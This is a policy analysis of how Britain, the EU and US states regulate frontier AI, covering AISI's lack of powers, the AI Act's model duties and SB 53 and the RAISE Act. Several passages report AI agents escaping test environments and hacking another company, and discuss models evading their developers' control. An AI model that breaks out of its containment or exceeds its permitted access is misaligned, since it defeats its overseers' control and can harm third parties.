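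Suppose a warehouse worker loses shifts because scheduling software underestimates how fast she works. She may not know that software made the decision. If she finds out, she needs her employer's data to show that the decision was wrong, and her employer may not understand the software. She can complain to the ICO, which covers the entire economy, or go to a tribunal, which could cost more than the wages she lost. A customer of a bank with a faulty AI adviser is much better placed because they can turn to a specialist regulator and a free ombudsman.

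AWO's method shows where protection is likely to fail, but its invented cases cannot show how often. Stephenson gave the committee a real case, in which HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, had tried to identify people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. Of the people it flagged, 63% had not left permanently. Some had returned across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. Stephenson said healthcare was well regulated by comparison, and that areas such as social security might need extra rules or support.

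In September 2026 the committee published its conclusions, also under the title *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body coordinating them. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a "principled and risk-based" regime for the others. It therefore wanted to keep broad principles but end the reliance on existing regulators, a combination the British debate often overlooks.

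### Responsibility for the model itself

The Joint Committee also objected that developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These deployers often have less money and information than developers and are less able to prevent harm. Regulating AI at the point of use tends to encourage this transfer of liability, because the regulator has authority over the hospital or employer using the model and holds that organisation responsible even if the fault arose in training.

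Data protection law is a partial exception. William Malcolm of the ICO told the committee that its remit covers personal data anywhere in the supply chain, from the training of a model to an app on someone's phone. The ICO can therefore question a developer about its training data without waiting for a bank or hospital to use the model. But this power covers only personal data, so it would not help if a model had learned from lawful data how to break into a power station. The law is hard to apply even to personal data, because people can ask an organisation to delete their data, but a trained model cannot simply delete what it has learned from that data. Malcolm suggested that filters and other safeguards might have to serve instead.

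Narayan defended the existing approach three weeks later, in evidence transcribed in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that the law treated AI like any other statistical method and that regulators mostly checked compliance after release. When asked which regulator could block a dangerous system before release, he mentioned a 2025 data law's conditions on automated decisions. He thought AI was closer to the internet than to a medicine. He also said that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the largest developers' models before release and helped them reduce the risks.

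Narayan's answer makes AISI essential to the British system, because regulators can wait until a product is on the market only if someone else checks beforehand for dangers too serious to discover afterwards.

### AISI's lack of legal powers

AISI began in 2023 and has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It works with developers by agreement. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, this arrangement cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

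Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the institute could not test some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to such testing at the government's AI safety summit the previous November. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the next government to publicly name the companies that had refused, which was one of the few penalties available.

In his October statement, Narayan described several weeks of work with developers and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The effort succeeded at least in part, since AISI was by then testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI would not have needed these negotiations if it had a legal right of access.

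Disagreement about safety may be the most difficult of the three. Suppose AISI finds that a new model can help an unskilled person attack an electricity network, but the developer believes its filters will stop such requests and plans to release the model within days. AISI can explain its results, suggest improvements and warn ministers, but it cannot order the developer to delay the release. The energy regulator can tell electricity companies to strengthen their defences.

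Voluntary cooperation has advantages. A company may show its unfinished work more readily to scientists who cannot fine it, and AISI can change its tests without consulting on new regulations. AISI's staff have learned a great deal this way. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports their finding that two OpenAI tools had beaten AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Such findings show the government how urgent the problem is, but the developer still decides what to do about its model.

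### Ten gaps and five approaches

The business committee opened its inquiry in October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind appeared next, followed by AISI, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework.

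| Gap identified by the committee | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Nobody has decided how much a model may help a hacker before it is too dangerous to release |
| Legal powers to obtain access to models | A developer refuses to let AISI test its next model |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A developer says its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, and no outsider has the right to check |
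| Controls on training, internal use and containment | A developer uses a powerful model on its own computers for months before selling it |
| Safety evidence before release | A developer launches a model without giving the government a safety case |
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | A model escapes from a test, and the government learns of it from the news |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Officials think a model on sale is dangerous but can only ask the developer to withdraw it |
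| Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and cannot recall the copies |
| Liability and redress | A victim cannot establish whether the developer or the deployer should pay |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An engineer stays silent about a danger for fear of being sued or dismissed |

Most of these gaps concern decisions that developers make before a sector regulator has anything to inspect, so better guidance for banks or a bigger budget for the EHRC would not fill them. Liability is the main exception, since it also affects people, such as AWO's hypothetical workers and claimants, who are harmed by ordinary products.

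Filling one gap may achieve little while others remain. If Parliament gave AISI a right to test models but gave nobody the power to stop a release, a model could still go on sale after AISI had proved it dangerous. A power to stop a release would be difficult to use fairly without an agreed threshold, and the developer could challenge the decision in court, much as MetLife challenged its designation in the United States. Setting the threshold will be hard, as *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement over what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

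Controls on companies' internal use of their own models are becoming more urgent. On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day. Liam Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. If a model's most important use is building another model, the riskiest period may come before it goes on sale.

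The committee thought that five approaches might be necessary together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Criminal penalties apply to the person who misuses a model, digital rights help the person harmed, and the duty to prevent harm falls on the developer. That duty would be a principle broad enough to cover dangers Parliament has not foreseen. Targeted laws could add specific rules, such as a deadline for reporting an incident.

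The committee accepted that each approach has limitations on its own and asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The proposed duty, for example, would improve on the white paper by placing a legal obligation on developers, but, as at Northern Rock, it would achieve little unless someone had the staff and legal powers to check on them.

### The promised safety law

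Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation but included no AI bill. Ministers talked of making developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and establishing the institute in law. They repeatedly delayed the bill, and by late 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

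Pressure to revive the idea grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. In September peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

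The government then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. The bill strengthens security requirements for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In his October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, including through reports of near misses.

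The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Its stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government would consult industry and then set out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers granted by an Act.

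Smith (2026) interpreted the clause much more broadly in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. The two accounts are compatible, because a clause can have a modest purpose and still be wide enough for a later government to use more ambitiously. The clause's effect will depend heavily on the secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely than a bill and cannot normally amend.

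If Smith is right about its scope, the clause could narrow the gaps in access and incident reporting, at least for cyber security. An amendment to a law designed mainly for hospitals, power companies and their suppliers would be an odd way to create Britain's first powers over frontier developers. A cyber security law is also a poor fit for other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later the government said it would add a commitment to review whether the new rules should also cover government services.

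### International agreement first

At the same hearing with senior MPs on 30 November, Burnham set out the government's wider policy. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

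Several of these aims correspond to gaps the committee identified, and Byrne wrote that Burnham had taken up many of the principles in its report. They disagree mainly about what should come first. Burnham indicated that international principles should precede a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Byrne's committee also wants a global convention in 2027, but alongside domestic measures in the short and medium term.

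An international agreement appeals to Britain because, as the committee acknowledged, companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond British jurisdiction. But negotiations can take years, and an agreement between governments would probably still need national laws to bind companies. In the meantime, Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The government also announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This funding could greatly increase how much AISI can test, but it does not give AISI a right of access to models.

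### Could a British law cost access to models?

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued more directly against legislation. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it acted alone, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having no rules. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release because he thought it would be counterproductive. Constantin, who reported the remarks, adds that officials feared creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools.

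While AISI's access to unreleased models is voluntary, a developer's threat to withdraw it is more believable than a threat to stop selling to British customers. A developer that withdrew access would lose some useful testing and goodwill but perhaps no sales, while one that stopped selling would lose its British revenue. If the law made testing a condition of sale, a developer could no longer refuse AISI and keep its British customers.

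Suppose a developer earns £2 billion a year in Britain and a legal duty to let AISI test its models would cost it £50 million. Leaving the country would cost forty times as much as complying, though a developer might still leave to discourage bigger countries from copying the law. A milder and more plausible version of Reynolds's worry is that testing would delay each British launch. If the delay were a month, the developer might launch elsewhere first, leaving British companies with an older model while their competitors use the new one.

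If Reynolds is right that Britain could lose access by passing a law that developers dislike, then AISI's access already depends on the government not passing one. This is a weakness in the current arrangement, because a regulator that relies on companies for access may hesitate to criticise them, and AISI has fewer powers than a regulator.

Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is right for products, since British law routinely applies to foreign cars, medicines and toys. It is less complete as an answer for a model that a California company trains and uses only internally. Parliament could require any developer that sells in Britain to report incidents involving all its models, including internal ones, and could fine its British business if it failed to report them. Parliament would have more direct authority over Google DeepMind, which has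 its headquarters in London. But British inspectors could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco without the company's consent or American help.

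## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union already has the kind of law that British ministers want to postpone. Since August 2025 its AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, including foreign companies that sell in Europe. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, which Britain's AI Security Institute can only request. But the Act relies less on rules than its reputation suggests, because its most important duty on frontier developers is a broad principle and each company still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

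### Two systems of enforcement

The first part of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished tools such as hiring software, and it resembles product safety law. The EU bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. High-risk uses have to meet requirements before and after they go on sale. Chatbots and some other systems face only transparency requirements, and most uses face no binding requirements at all. In finance, the high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not detecting fraud, according to Lehtmets (2026), in *OpenAI just made the case for FIDA. Is the EU listening?*

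National authorities enforce most of these requirements (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service, 2026). Each country needs a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. It also needs a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines after sale. Existing regulators do some of this work. For example, a financial supervisor may check a bank's loan software. The EU's horizontal law therefore depends partly on sector regulators, though people usually present the two as alternatives.

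The second part covers the underlying general-purpose models. *Article 88*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of model developers and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. A French or Polish authority cannot fine a developer for breaching these duties, but it can ask the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, notes that the AI Office must also help a national authority that cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. British regulators have no equivalent body.

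### Which companies and models the duties cover

The model duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to a European Commission Q&A page. They also apply to a developer that sells only its own chatbot, because selling the chatbot places the model inside it on the market. The Future of Life Institute thinks the duties could even apply to a developer that sells its model only in Asia, if another company builds the model into a product for Europe, but this reading is unconfirmed.

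The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. For example, a hospital that adjusts a model to suit its own records would not normally become a model provider.

The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). But under the Commission's interpretation, an internal model can count as "on the market" if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens applicants for jobs in the developer's Dublin office would probably count, but one that only helps its developer build the next model is harder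 to classify.

### The computing threshold

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the Act (European Commission consolidated text), a model is classed this way if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

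A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office should therefore hear about many frontier models while they are still in training, when a sector regulator would have nothing to inspect.

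A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risks. Its developer can argue that it does not because of its particular characteristics, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, taking into account its capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

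This flexibility is useful because computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Under a recital that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the presumption would not apply. Meanwhile, a model that just crossed the threshold might be far less capable than the leading models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cited an estimate that training at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford it.

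The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. This is easier than amending the statute, but the Commission still has to notice that the threshold is out of date.

### What developers must do

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic duties for developers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds four for models with systemic risk. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, have fewer duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

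| Duty | Most models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
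| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | No | No | Yes |

These duties would have helped the bank whose AI adviser forgot when a customer needed her savings, if the bank had been in the EU. The developer would have had to provide, and keep up to date, enough information for the bank to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A small bank would not have had to negotiate for this information. If the developer had refused, the bank could have complained to the AI Office, using the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

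But developers have to give detailed test results only to the authorities, and only on request, and they can withhold trade secrets from their customers. The Commission would have struggled to order a developer to fix the fault, because the basic duties concern documentation and copyright, not the quality of the model's answers. Forgetting details in a long conversation is probably not a systemic risk either, because the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The EU's horizontal law therefore leaves many ordinary faults in a model to the companies that use the model and the regulators that oversee those companies.

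### Risk assessment, from the Act to a company's document

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including those that arise during development. It states this as a principle, without listing tests or setting a maximum level of risk, so a developer cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy the Commission.

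The code of practice makes the duty more specific. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025, shortly before its guidelines for general-purpose models (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also write a safety framework, define levels of risk, decide whether the risk from each model is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report explaining its decision.

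Some of the code's requirements are fixed rules. For example, a company must make its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the code leaves the company to propose the level of risk at which it will hold back a model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defined "High" and "Critical" capability in each. A model reached "High" in cybersecurity if, among other things, it could automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a "High" model, and also during development for a "Critical" one. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

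By then OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category, but the code published three months later included harmful manipulation. The code can therefore make a company examine a risk it would otherwise have left out, though it has less influence over how much of that risk the company accepts.

The duty is a principle supplemented by procedural rules. The AI Office can easily check whether a company sent its report, but it must use judgement to decide whether the company chose a sensible threshold. Schuett and colleagues recommended roughly this arrangement, starting with principles and closely overseeing how developers interpret them. As under Basel II, the danger is that companies assess their own risks. If the AI Office mostly checks that the documents exist and follow the right format, a company could comply fully while setting a threshold that is far too high.

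### The legal force of the code

Developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A developer can get that presumption only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

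Companies still have good reasons to sign. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they will benefit from increased trust. It must also take their commitments into account when setting a fine. This approach resembles the FSA's "regulatory dividend" and could save the AI Office time, provided that the office still examines the companies that sign.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral were among the first. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under a purely voluntary system, regulators could have done nothing about Meta's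 refusal. AISI faced this problem when some developers did not let it test their models before release.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

In the earlier example of a model that could help someone attack an electricity network, AISI could only advise and warn. The European process could go further:

1. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, votes by simple majority to issue an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

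2. The AI Office demands the developer's documents and test results.

3. After consulting a board of national representatives, the AI Office evaluates the model itself or appoints experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can request access to the model and even its source code.

4. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request better safeguards under the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market.

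Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores these requirements up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission has to show that the breach was intentional or negligent and give the company a hearing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

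The process has no fixed deadline after the first two weeks, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the model could be on sale for months while the AI Office evaluates it. The Commission's most drastic power is to order a model's withdrawal from the European market. Withdrawal would not remove the model from the American market or necessarily stop the developer from using it internally, even though the developer's duty to assess risks covers development.

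The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a company's risk assessments and suggests improvements. It held these dialogues during the first year of the duties and planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026, using its formal powers if the dialogues proved insufficient. This is close to what Black meant by substantive principles-based regulation. Its value depends on whether the AI Office is willing to issue an order when dialogue fails. There is little evidence on this so far, although the Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents that left their test environments.

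### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules for high-risk systems had more trouble getting started. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards for the details of the requirements, but the standards were late. Member states were also slow to appoint their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

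On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the original high-risk requirements were due to apply. It postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

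The Omnibus also tried to reduce overlap with sector law. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where sector law offers equivalent or better protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. The Omnibus went further for machinery, to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly. The Commission will write equivalent requirements into machinery law instead.

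For general-purpose AI, the change went in the opposite direction. The AI Office gained exclusive responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and for many systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, which could include a developer's own chatbot. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems that banks provide. Within its new remit, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover, which is about €2.7 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

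These inspection powers apply to the systems, not to the separate duties on models, so they don't include a general right to inspect how a company trains its next model. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create sexualised images of people without their consent.

All this gives the AI Office more work. The Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled research and industrial policy. The amended Act says the Office must have "adequate resources", but doesn't specify a number or guarantee a budget. The EU's legislators also called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The number of staff who examine each frontier developer may matter more than the total, since the FSA had far more employees than the AI Office and still assigned only three permanently to Northern Rock.

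### Problems of horizontal law and problems of the EU's version

Overlap with sector law is hard to avoid in any horizontal statute, because medicines, cars and banks already have their own rules. Vague requirements are also hard to avoid. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2023 that the bodies filling in the details would need to resist capture by industry, and that a law was unlikely to remain effective if it stayed the same while AI changed quickly.

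Other difficulties come from the EU's choices. It set deadlines before the standards existed and relied on 27 countries to create or appoint authorities. Its budget determines how many people the AI Office can hire. The EU also chose to exclude research models, although a horizontal law could apply from the start of training. A legislature could avoid most of the problems with the high-risk rules by regulating only frontier developers and leaving high-risk uses to existing regulators.

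South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers the whole economy. It sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and lending, and safety duties for models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Korea did not have to wait for 27 countries to appoint authorities, but several of its agencies already had overlapping powers over digital companies, and the new law raised further questions about how they should cooperate. Korea's experience supports the view that overlap comes with horizontal law, while the delays in appointing national authorities were specific to Europe. The evidence is limited because the Korean law is less than a year old and its penalties are small.

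### The dispute over cost and rigidity

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main requirements by two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect in August, but later agreed that the requirements for high-risk systems needed more time.

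The Omnibus supports part of the companies' case. Its preamble acknowledges that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected", but attributes this to late standards and national arrangements, which made it hard for companies to know what to do. That is evidence of poor preparation more than of excessive requirements. The EU also softened a duty to ensure that staff understood AI, after companies complained that it was unsuitable for some of them and especially burdensome for small ones.

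The case against the model duties is weaker. Suppose that meeting the extra duties for systemic risk takes 20 people at €200,000 each, or €4 million a year. A company that spends €1 billion on training can easily afford this, but a smaller company that has just crossed the threshold with a €40 million model might not, because the team would cost a tenth as much as the model. This is a good argument for updating the threshold as training gets cheaper, rather than for abolishing the duties. The number of signatures on the code also suggests that most developers can accept the duties, though some may have signed mainly to avoid proving compliance another way.

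Both sides can cite the Omnibus when arguing about whether the Act is too rigid. The EU amended a major statute in less than eight months, which is fast for a legislature but slow for frontier AI. Companies spent most of that time preparing for a deadline that might not apply. The Act's more flexible parts, such as the adjustable threshold and the broad duty to assess risks, apply to frontier models.

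Defenders of the Act see the delays as a risk. Paech thinks delay makes later intervention harder and criticises governments for simplifying digital rules before testing them. The Omnibus exempts most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers after the December deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches a similar tool a month later will have to meet them. Frequent updates may end many of these exemptions, depending on which changes the authorities consider significant.

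## The United States: sector agencies and state laws on frontier developers

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies apply older laws to AI in their own fields, much as British regulators do. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws regulating companies that train frontier models. These laws address risks that no federal agency clearly covers, including those from a developer's internal use of its models. But they mostly require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, and they give nobody the power to stop a dangerous release.

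### A medical device and the model beneath it

Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for lung tumours in chest X-rays, and the software runs on another company's general-purpose model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the company needs the agency's permission to sell it. For a moderate-risk device, this usually means showing that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Once the software is on sale, the FDA can inspect the company, require reports of deaths and serious injuries, and order a recall.

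The FDA also regulates updates. A device maker normally needs fresh clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety, although since 2022 it has been able to agree a plan for certain changes with the agency in advance. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 200 patients who have a tumour, then misses 30 after the developer updates its model. The FDA can hold the device company responsible for adopting the new version without proper tests, and can take the product off the market.

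The FDA has little control over the developer of a general-purpose model used in a medical device. Its quality rules bind the maker of the finished device, which has to check its suppliers, but generally do not bind companies that only supply components. A developer that does not market its model for medical use can train, change and sell it without the FDA's approval. If a doctor uploads an X-ray to a general chatbot, there may be no medical device for the FDA to regulate, because its authority depends on the use the maker intended.

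Other agencies are in a similar position. Lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, even if a model made the decision, and the road safety regulator can order a recall of cars with faulty driving software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to a horizontal regulator, since it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. It could sue a developer that lied to customers about a model's safety, but it would be harder to act against one that made no false claims and used a dangerous model only internally.

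### The 2024 plan for cross-sector oversight

The federal government identified this weakness in March 2024. In a report on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a body that advises the president, recommended keeping oversight specific to each sector but adding "cross-sectoral horizontal capacity". In its fact sheet, NTIA suggested national registries of high-risk AI uses, harmful incidents and audits, along with government oversight of evaluation and certification where necessary. A registry of incidents could show when the same model was failing in several sectors.

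NTIA could only advise. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) noted that the report might influence how agencies carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a law to create the registries. States have since adopted a small part of what NTIA wanted, and only for the most extreme risks.

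### Which developers the state laws cover

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out that the law regulates model developers, not the businesses that deploy the models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does the same. This is entity-based regulation, like the American system for designating large financial companies, except that a developer falls under the law automatically when it meets the definition. No council has to vote, so a developer cannot escape the way MetLife did.

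*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. By the usual estimate, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to cross California's threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

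The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has no product to sell yet could train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a safety plan. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions.

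Both laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

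### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe what it left out and why.

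Every three months, a large developer also sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. No sector regulator in the X-ray example would receive anything like this. In California, the developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" itself, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment the following March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of California's definitions but differs in how the state will administer the law.

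| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
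| Power to add detail | The legislature must amend the law's main definitions | The office can write regulations, including new reporting duties |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

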